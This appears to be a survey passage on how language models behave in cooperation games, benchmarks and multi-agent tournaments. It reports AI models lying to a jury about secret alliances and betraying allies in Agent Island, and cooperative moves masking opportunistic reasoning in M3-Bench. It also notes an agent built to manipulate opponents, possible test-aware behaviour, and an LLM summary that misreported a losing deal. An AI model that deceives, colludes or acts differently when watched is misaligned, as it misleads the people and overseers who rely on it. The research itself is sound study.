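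Repetition produced the most cooperation in the trust game, where, in theory, sustaining cooperation requires the highest chance of another round. It produced much less in the traveler's dilemma, where the required chance is lowest, so the strength of the incentive can't explain how the models played. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, before their co-players had done anything.

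The average also depends on which models are playing, because it gives each of the six equal weight. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator, which lowered the scores of every model that played with them. The last column shows results under replicator dynamics, where more successful models become more common. Cooperation then became almost universal under repetition, mediation and contracts, so the large gaps between those three mechanisms come from including less successful models. Without any mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative agents.

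A player can do badly even under a good contract. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice to the models that still defected.

The experiment included only three runs for each combination of players, game and mechanism, but more than 50,000 decisions in total, so the averages are much more reliable than the result for any one pairing.

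### Why reputation helped so little

In theory, reputation can support full cooperation in all four games. But in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, when no player had a record yet, every model except the two versions of Gemini free-rode or undercut its partners 50 to 100% of the time. Players then defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. Because partners changed every round, an early defection could affect a player's dealings with others it had never met.

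The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. If cooperating doesn't lead to better treatment later, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate. When Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the models' explanations for their moves, reciprocity didn't appear in the reputation setting, but 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about what other players intended.

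In a repeated game, two players can start cooperating as soon as each responds to what the other does. Reputation works only if the whole population interprets the records in the same way, and the prompts didn't suggest a rule for interpreting them. The theory shows that cooperation works if everyone follows the good-standing rule, but six models that judge records separately may never arrive at that rule.

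Extra information may have made the records harder to use. The full record scored lower than the short one, although in theory it should work better. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, showing fewer past rounds also tended to increase cooperation, as did lowering the chance of another round. A lower chance of another round should have weakened the incentive to cooperate, so this last result suggests that the models' choices didn't carefully account for the future value of a good reputation.

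### Gossip instead of records

In some earlier work, language models also had to judge partners by their past behavior. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a donor game, in which one player can give something up so that another gains more than the first gives up. According to Tewolde and colleagues, each model played only with copies of itself and saw only the latest move of its partner and of each player in the chain of earlier partners.

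In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents produce the information themselves. An agent writes a message of under 150 words to the whole community and labels its tone as praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. It also explains how its choice follows from its reasoning.

In one set of results, six of eight models cooperated in 0 to 2% of cases, while Llama 4 Maverick cooperated in 54% and GPT-4o mini in 96%. The table marks lower cooperation and even lower rewards as better, so it presumably describes a situation in which a self-interested agent gains nothing by giving. By that standard, GPT-4o mini cooperated too much. These figures cover only one condition, so they don't measure how much gossip raises cooperation.

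Gossip is likely to work differently from CoopEval's records. In CoopEval, the program gives an agent's next partner an accurate list of the agent's recent moves, and the partner has to decide what they mean. A gossip message goes to everyone and already contains a judgment. If one agent publicly criticizes another for refusing to help, the others learn what happened and that someone considers it wrong.

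A shared view of what a partner's conduct means could matter more than the amount of information about it. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, Nowak's threshold for indirect reciprocity is a 50% chance of knowing a partner's reputation. Players always saw their partner's recent conduct, so the models seem to have lacked a shared view of what it meant, which gossip might provide.

The populations may also have made a difference. CoopEval put six different models together, while *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* reports results for one type of agent at a time. Copies of one model are more likely to judge behaviour the same way. But an agent can lie in a message, whereas CoopEval's records are always true. Researchers could find out which of these differences matters by running one game with the same models and switching only between records and gossip.

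### The same dilemmas as high-stakes stories

People who use language models rarely present a decision as a table of payoffs. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns six two-player games into 1,535 stories about dangers from AI. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. Both countries would be better off if both accepted limits, but each would gain an advantage if it alone refused.

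The researchers started with 1,612 entries in a repository of AI risks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 identified 604 that involved strategic interaction, wrote 1,816 stories based on them and rejected those that were unrealistic or didn't fit the intended game. As a check, two people classified 30 of the stories by game and agreed on 26.

Cobben and colleagues scored 15 models by how often they chose the action that would lead to the highest total payoff for the two sides. The models failed to do so 39% of the time. Results for some of the models show how much they differed:

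| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 72% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 72% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B | 13% | 38% | 33% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 35% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 almost always defected in CoopEval's single-shot prisoner's dilemma but usually cooperated in the stories. CoopEval tells the model to maximize its own points, while the defence minister's story mentions moral costs, public fear and the risk of accidental war, so a model might choose limits to protect people who aren't players in the game. Defection in an abstract game therefore doesn't predict what a model will do in a realistic one, but this comparison can't show which part of the description changed the model's choice.

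The 39% figure also combines different kinds of failure. About a third of the stories are prisoner's dilemmas, in which the socially worse action can serve the player's own interests. In a stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone does badly, so choosing the safe action suggests distrust of the other player more than greed. Gemini 3 Flash usually cooperated in the stag hunts but not in the prisoner's dilemmas, and GPT-5.2 did the reverse.

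Changes to the rules also improved socially beneficial outcomes here, by up to 31%. As in CoopEval, mediation was one of the most effective changes, and in the stories it was the most effective.

### When moves, reasons and messages disagree

An agent can cooperate because it wants the relationship to last, or because it is waiting for a better moment to betray its partner. Its moves may look the same in both cases. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores agents separately on what they do, how they explain it and what they tell other players.

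The researchers tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 mixed-motive games, ranging from single choices between two players to group games with hidden roles, with and without communication. They used fixed rules to score the moves on measures such as payoffs, cooperation and retaliation. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the explanations, and a language model sorted the messages into 15 categories.

Models that reason at greater length often had excellent scores for their explanations and much lower ones for their messages. The difference was especially large in the most difficult group of games, in which players have private information:

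| Model | Moves | Explanations | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.2 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 81.5 | 90.0 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |

DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale scored 2 points higher than the ordinary version for its moves, 17.8 points higher for its explanations and 16.8 points lower for its messages, so a score based on moves alone would have made the two versions look almost the same. Xie and colleagues also found cases in which a model's moves were cooperative but its reasoning was opportunistic. The best models could get better results than people, but people's moves, explanations and messages were more consistent with one another.

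The scores for explanations are the least certain part of the test. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was also one of the 11 contestants, and models that write more may give a judge more to reward. A written explanation also may not match the process that produced the move. A mismatch between the scores is a good reason to examine an agent more closely, but it doesn't prove that the agent is planning a betrayal.

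### Does stronger reasoning make models less cooperative?

Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 studies reporting that reasoning models cooperate less: Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, and *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. *Corrupted by Reasoning* also finds that these models become free-riders in public goods games. In a lay summary of *CoopEval*, the researchers likewise write that smarter models tend to behave more selfishly.

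CoopEval's own results don't show such a trend. Gemini 3 Flash defected in the single-shot games both with and without reasoning. When the games were repeated, it scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, neither the chat nor the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.1 ever cooperated. These comparisons largely hold the underlying model constant, but when both versions always defect, we can't tell whether reasoning would have made a more cooperative model selfish. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models without reasoning may now defect because companies train them on text from reasoning models.

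In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern when they compared three small reasoning models with two small instruction-tuned models in the prisoner's dilemma. In single-round games with no information about the partner's reputation, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the instruction-tuned models 20%. The reasoning models also responded more strongly to reputation. Their cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with well-regarded partners than with badly regarded ones, compared with 37 points for the instruction-tuned models.

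In 30-round games, the reasoning models also cooperated 29 points more with generous opponents than with exploitative ones, while the instruction-tuned models cooperated almost equally with both. The reasoning models were 49 points less likely to cooperate after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. The instruction-tuned models were 7 points more likely to cooperate after a betrayal, which made them easy to exploit.

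Jung and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning models are too short-sighted. In some of its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B calculated the expected payoffs for a single round and defected because defection paid more, without considering the effect on later rounds. They then added a sentence saying that maximizing the immediate payoff might not produce the highest total. The gap between the model's cooperation with generous and exploitative opponents rose from 53 to 80 points. The paper's summary table compares the 80 with the three-model average of 29, which makes the added sentence look more effective than it was. The same sentence didn't help the instruction-tuned model they tested.

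The five models in this study come from different developers and differ in much more than reasoning, so the results don't establish that reasoning makes models more cooperative. But together with CoopEval, they are strong evidence against a general rule that reasoning makes models less cooperative. The GT-HarmBench results are also evidence against such a rule, since two advanced models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, chose the cooperative action in 98% and 2% of the prisoner's dilemmas, respectively.

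Whether defection is a fault depends on the goal. CoopEval instructs models to maximize their own points. In a single-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns one more point whatever the co-player does, so a model that defects has followed its instructions. The same holds in the public goods game, where keeping the contribution gains half a point. In the traveler's dilemma, the argument for naming the lowest price also depends on players expecting one another to be selfish and rational.

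A model can even cooperate in such a game by mistake. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o recognized that one move was always better but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

A game between copies may be an exception. If a model knows that its co-player will reason exactly as it does, it might conclude that both will make the same choice, in which case cooperating gives each 2 points instead of 1. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning about the players could change the answer, and they mention cooperation based on similarity as a subject for later work.

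Someone responsible for a whole system of agents cares about the total payoff, not just one player's. If every agent defects in the prisoner's dilemma, that total is half what it could have been. Changing the rules can still get selfish agents to cooperate, and CoopEval suggests that this works well with capable models. An agent is more clearly at fault when it fails to cooperate even though cooperating would serve its own interests, as GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o regularly did in CoopEval's stag hunt.

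### Language models and the Junior High Game

No published study appears to have had language models play the Junior High Game. The agents that Skaggs and Crandall tested were purpose-built programs, and so were Kretchmer and Crandall's chat agents.

A language model could play the game through the same kind of text exchange, but with eight players and 16 tokens each, it would have about 9.2 million possible moves in every round, compared with two in the prisoner's dilemma. The influence table has 64 entries, so showing all of it for 30 rounds would add 1,920 numbers to the prompt. The models tested in CoopEval cooperated less when they saw more of their partners' histories, so how researchers summarize this table could greatly affect the results.

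The game would also test how a model handles the power it gains by stealing and the retaliation that may follow, which studies of single-shot choices leave out.

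## Tournaments between language models

In a tournament, language model agents play many games against one another, and researchers rank them by their results. These games usually let several players talk freely, so agents can form and break alliances, which few of the controlled dilemmas allowed.

### Diplomacy, with and without conquest

Diplomacy was an early test of this kind. In this board game, players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private before everyone moves at the same time, and they are free to break their promises.

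In 2022, a team at Meta presented Cicero, which combines a language model with strategic planning, and reported that it played Diplomacy at a human level. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero wins most of its games but concludes that it hasn't mastered communication or persuasion. According to the paper, that would require keeping its messages consistent with its moves, discussing strategy and alliances as well as tactics, and using messages to persuade, deceive and negotiate. People were still better at these things. Cicero's wins therefore probably owe more to choosing good moves than to persuading other players, though a win rate alone can't show how much each contributed.

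Ordinary Diplomacy is zero-sum, but *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) changed the scoring so that players could benefit from peace. The paper analysed mutual demilitarization, in which all the powers give up their forces, as a possible equilibrium. It also found that more communication was associated with higher welfare. Because a country that disarms is easy to attack, the paper also included games in which one or two powers tried to exploit the rest.

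### Agent Island

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) has no map or armies, and its players only talk and vote. The game imitates the television show *Survivor*. Seven different models play under random names. In each of the first five rounds, every player picks another for a private conversation, tells the whole group why it should stay, and votes in private to eliminate someone. The player with the most votes is out, and the program breaks ties at random. Everyone then updates a written memory of the game so far.

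After five rounds, two players remain. Each makes a final speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. A player therefore has to get rivals removed without losing their votes.

In one published game, players XTFR and ZJLW agreed in the first round not to vote against each other. In the third round, with five players left, QSZX complained that XTFR and PXBB were using almost the same phrases and must be working together. PXBB had just announced that the two had agreed on a rule for choosing targets. XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW then voted QSZX out, partly for making such accusations. In the fifth round, XTFR and PXBB eliminated ZJLW, XTFR's first ally. PXBB beat XTFR in the final. Both had told the jury that they had decided independently, although by their own accounts they had voted against the same player in every round since the second.

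### From wins to skill

Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and ranked them with a Plackett-Luce model. This gives each model $i$ a positive number $\lambda_i$ for its skill, and the chance that it wins a game is its share of the total skill at the table:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_{j} \lambda_j}.$$

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with an estimated skill of 5.64. Against six models with a skill of 1 each, it should win $5.64/11.64$, or 48%, of its games. An average player in a seven-player game wins 14%.

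GPT-5.2 came second with a skill of 3.10. If one of these two models wins a game, the chance that the winner is GPT-5.5 is

$$\frac{5.64}{5.64 + 3.10} \approx 0.645.$$

Murphy's own figure, which allows for uncertainty in both skills, is 0.644. Only the ratio of the skills matters here. Many other rating systems use a logarithmic scale, on which a gap of 2.54 could mean a 93% chance of winning, so readers could easily think the lead is much bigger than it is.

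Murphy's results put the chance that GPT-5.5 is the better player at about 99.8%, but the weaker model should still win more than a third of the games that either of them wins.

The estimates come from a Bayesian calculation that starts by assuming a skill of about 1 for every model. Its result is roughly

$$\lambda_i \approx \frac{1 + \text{games won by } i}{1 + \sum_{g} 1/S_g},$$

where the sum runs over the games that model $i$ played and $S_g$ is the total skill of the seven players in game $g$. A game at a table with a total skill of 14 adds 0.07 to the bottom of the fraction, and a game at a table with a total of 7 adds 0.14. Losing to strong players therefore costs a model about half as much.

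| Rank | Model | Skill | 95% range | Games | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 3.73–7.97 | 152 | 45% |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 2.07–4.57 | 249 | 31% |
| 3 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.86 | 1.84–4.21 | 246 | 28% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.07 | 1.38–3.05 | 268 | 22% |
| 7 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.82 | 0.37–4.67 | 5 | 40% |
| 14 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.13 | 0.72–1.72 | 275 | 13% |
| 20 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.02–3.35 | 1 | 0% |
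| 42 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.26 | 0.05–0.65 | 52 | 4% |

These are the standings from May 2026. Some ranks mean very little. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro lost its only game but ranks 20th of 49 because its estimate has barely moved from the starting assumption. The differences between neighbours are also mostly small compared with their uncertainty ranges. The scoring adds to this uncertainty because it counts only who won and ignores who was eliminated first and who reached the final.

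### Votes for models from the same company

Murphy also examined how the eliminated players voted when the two finalists came from different companies. Models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own company than other models were (95% range 4.7 to 11.8). The preference was strongest for OpenAI finalists, at 15.7 points. The estimates for Google (10.4), xAI (7.5) and Anthropic (3.7) were all too uncertain to establish a preference.

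The comparison group includes models from the rival finalist's company, and these may have favored the rival when voting. If they did, the gap between jurors from a finalist's own company and neutral jurors is smaller than 8.3 points.

A preference of this size rarely decides a game. If four of the five jurors vote by tossing a coin, they split evenly three times in eight, and the fifth juror's vote matters only in those cases. Raising that juror's support by 8.3 points therefore adds about 3 points to the finalist's chance of winning, or about 6 points at the OpenAI rate. Favouritism also can't easily explain why GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.2, because both are OpenAI models. But it conflicts with the ranking formula, which assumes that a model's skill is the same no matter which models it plays against.

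Murphy doesn't test what causes the preference. The jurors aren't told which company made each finalist, since all the names are random. Models from one company may have learned similar standards for a good speech, so a juror might prefer the speech that most resembles its own. It might also recognise the style of a related model. Or models from the same company may cooperate more during the game, and jurors may then favour their former allies. Researchers could remove any effect of alliances by showing the speeches to jurors that hadn't played in that game. They could then have another program rewrite the speeches in a neutral style and see whether the preference disappears.

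### The Concordia contest

Agent Island's players all follow the same rules in every game, but agents in the contest that Smith and colleagues ran for the NeurIPS 2024 conference had to cope with new situations as well as unfamiliar players. The contest used Concordia, a simulation in which agents describe in words what they want to do and a language model acting as game master decides what happens.

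Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the program around it, such as its memory, its prompts and any calculations. The contest therefore compared ways of building an agent, not language models. It had five types of scenario:

| Scenario | What the players can gain together | Where their interests conflict |
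|---|---|---|
| Reality show | High payoffs in small games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Each can gain by betraying the others |
| Pub | An evening with friends | Each prefers a different pub |
| Haggling | A sale that benefits buyer and seller | The price |
| Strike | Higher wages if enough workers strike | Those who keep working still get paid |
| Two villages | A joint defence against raiders | Who contributes, and what each village's people will accept |

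Teams practised on public versions of these scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 new ones, mostly with co-players who were open to cooperation. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), the average agent scored 0.426. Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' simple baseline, called the rational agent.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the social skills they expected it to require. Average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, for example by punishing players who break a norm of cooperation.

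The evidence for each skill is less certain. Two types of scenario, the reality show and the strike, test whether agents discourage antisocial behaviour, but the organisers also labelled both as tests of persuasion and calculation. An agent that fails to stop its colleagues from breaking a strike may have argued badly or not tried to stop them.

In a haggling game, an agent playing a fruit seller said it had paid two coins for each apple, then offered to sell them for one and a half, and later for one and a quarter. If the first statement was true, the agent was offering to lose up to three quarters of a coin on every apple. The organisers also used a language model to summarise how agents behaved. Its summary was favourable, describing the seller as flexible and the result as a pragmatic agreement. Such summaries can evidently fail to show whether a deal was good.

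### How the Concordia ranking changed

The organisers ranked the agents with Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend on the results of pairwise comparisons. The top five agents and the baseline then played together in a final stage:

| Agent | First stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
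| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| Baseline | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |

MegaMind ranked first in the first stage and last in the final. Three other ranking methods put it fourth in the final, but all of them rank taehun_cgcal first. The first-stage order was not very secure, because only 24 Elo points separated first place from fourth. Under the standard Elo formula, a lead of that size means doing better in only about 53% of comparisons.

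The change may also reflect the new co-players. MegaMind chooses between several prepared personalities based on how its opponents behave. taehun_cgcal looks for common ground among the other agents while still pursuing its own profit. Choosing a personality might work well with the organisers' background players and badly with other contestants, although Smith and colleagues don't test this.

Several teams also reported that their agents did much better in the practice scenarios than in the final tests, which suggests the teams had fitted their agents too closely to the practice scenarios. Since every agent ran on the same small model from 2024, the scores don't show how well today's models would do.

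### When opponents break the rules

*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a much larger tournament, held for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents and played 29,571 games. It used four games, which differed greatly in how often agents broke the rules in the final stage:

| Game | What players do | Games with an error | What an invalid move does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Three players talk, then cooperate with or defect against each opponent | 0% | Counts as cooperation |
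| Colonel Blotto | Two players secretly divide troops among battlefields | 8.5% | Ends the game if repeated |
| Codenames | Two teams guess words from one-word clues | 38.6% | An illegal clue ends the game |
| Secret Mafia | A hidden minority eliminates players, and the others try to vote it out | 50.3% | Often corrected, but can be fatal if repeated |

Only the prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game in the sense used here. Its error rate is zero partly because the program replaces any invalid move with "cooperate". An agent that can't write a valid move would therefore look cooperative.

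Secret Mafia has the opposite problem, because an agent can win through other players' errors. The highest-ranked agent among those built on small models made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129. An opponent's error ended 61 games. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, while a full game takes 8 to 12, so most of them stopped before any real deception or detective work took place.

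This can rank the wrong agent first. Suppose agent A wins 70% of the games it finishes but loses 20% of all its games by breaking a rule, while agent B wins 50% of the games it finishes and never breaks a rule. If their opponents never break rules, A wins 56% of its games and B wins 50%.

Now suppose that the opponents break a rule in half of the games that A or B hasn't already lost by breaking one. A loses 20% of its games through its own errors and wins 40% through its opponents' errors. It wins 70% of the remaining 40%, for a total of 68%. B wins half of its games through its opponents' errors and half of the games that no error decides, for a total of 75%. B now ranks higher, although neither has changed and A is still better at the game. A's skill affects only the 40% of its games that rule violations don't decide.

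The organisers suggest that a high rank probably measures an agent's ability to survive other players' mistakes when more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical game that ends early stops before half its expected length.

### A fixed set of opponents

To reduce the problem for future agents, the organisers released a reference set of opponents that no longer change. It contains three agents for the first three games and four for Secret Mafia, chosen for high ratings and few errors. A new agent plays a fixed schedule against them, including 96 games of Secret Mafia. The schedule balances roles because members of the mafia win more often than other players. Only the new agent's rating changes, and the results list its errors separately from those of its opponents.

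The four Secret Mafia opponents lost between 0% and 9% of their tournament games through their own errors, with an average of 4%. If a new agent faces five of them at once, and each has an independent 4% chance of making a fatal error, at least one will do so in about 18% of games. In the example, A would then win 60% and B 59%. The better player again ranks first, but by only one percentage point, so anyone who uses the reference set still needs to check the error counts.

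The organisers chose the Secret Mafia opponents partly for their high ratings, but those ratings came from the same error-filled games. These agents follow the rules reliably but may be less reliable as examples of skilled play. Because they never change, developers can also train an agent specifically to beat them. Agent Island is less vulnerable to this because new models keep joining, but its ratings depend on which models are playing.

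### What a single prize does to cooperation

Every game of Agent Island has exactly one winner, so an alliance can only shift chances of winning from one group of players to another. Seven equally good players each have a 14% chance. If three of them form a pact and remove the other four, each ally's chance rises to 33% and the outsiders' chances fall to zero. The alliance also has to end in betrayal, since only two players reach the final and one of them loses. In the Junior High Game, by contrast, players who give to one another can all become more popular.

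By this measure, Agent Island isn't a mixed-motive game for all the players as a group, although smaller groups can gain by working together. But its jury gives players a reason to limit their betrayals, because those they betray choose the winner.

A single prize can remove the benefit of cooperation even from a game that was designed to have one. MindGames gives a reward of +1 to whoever has the most points at the end of its three-player prisoner's dilemma, including anyone who ties for first, and −1 to everyone else. The table works out one round with the payoffs from CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 against 0 if only one defects):

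| What Ann, Ben and Cal do | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 4, 4, 4 | +1, +1, +1 |
| Everyone defects | 2, 2, 2 | +1, +1, +1 |
| Ann and Ben cooperate with each other; everyone else defects | 3, 3, 2 | +1, +1, −1 |
| Ann defects against both; Ben and Cal cooperate with everyone | 6, 2, 2 | +1, −1, −1 |

Full cooperation produces twice as many points as full defection, but the reward is the same. Players who care only about the reward have no reason to prefer cooperation, and if they cooperate, they risk falling behind someone who defects. Cooperation is still useful in the third row, but as a way to beat Cal.

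One team's trained agents ended up always defecting in this game. *MINDGAMES* attributes this to training on too narrow a range of opponents. The reward could also have contributed, but the paper doesn't examine this.

A leaderboard can have a similar effect on the people who build agents. The Concordia scenarios reward players for finding deals that benefit both sides, but only one team could finish first in the contest. One team told the organisers that it had built an agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning in what it called a "zero-sum competitive environment".

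The cleanest way to measure the effect of a prize would be to change only the scoring and keep the players and rules the same. Welfare Diplomacy comes fairly close: it examined how GPT-4 played against copies of itself in both the standard game and the new one. Agent Island could support a stricter test, in which some games reward only the winner and others also reward players for each round they survive or for how well their partners do.

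### Does a rank predict behaviour elsewhere?

MindGames provides some evidence that a tournament rank carries over to new opponents. A team called In2AI trained a model with 8 billion parameters and entered it in both divisions of the three-game competition, one for small models and one without limits. It came first in both, ahead of an agent that used OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 with prompts alone. Ranks carried over less well from one game to another. In Codenames, another team's small model had a higher rating than In2AI's.

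The link looks weaker still across different kinds of test. GPT-5.4 has an Agent Island skill of 2.52, so it should win about 69% of the games that either it or Gemini 3.1 Pro wins. But Gemini coordinated far better with its teammates in the survival world of Alem. GPT-5.2 also ranks well above Claude Opus 4.5 in Agent Island, but Claude chose the socially best action more often in GT-HarmBench's stories. Two pairs of models are far too few to establish a pattern, but they show that one model can be better than another at winning votes and worse at working with a team or choosing what is best for everyone.

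Murphy warns that behaviour in Agent Island may not carry over to situations with higher stakes, since the models receive no reward for winning. In a funding proposal for the project, Murphy also lists several ways the game's results could be misleading. Models might behave differently because they recognise a test. The fixed rules might rule out tactics available in real competition. A model might also be able to manipulate others but choose not to, in which case a low rank would reflect restraint rather than inability.

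That last possibility makes it hard to tell from a model's rank whether it is safe or unsafe, because a model could win by being persuasive and keeping its word or by lying well. Murphy has published the private conversations along with the votes, so researchers could count how often each model breaks a promise and score that separately from winning. They could then give the same models a shared task outside the game, with real chances to help or betray a partner, and test whether the rank or the record of broken promises better predicts how each model behaves.
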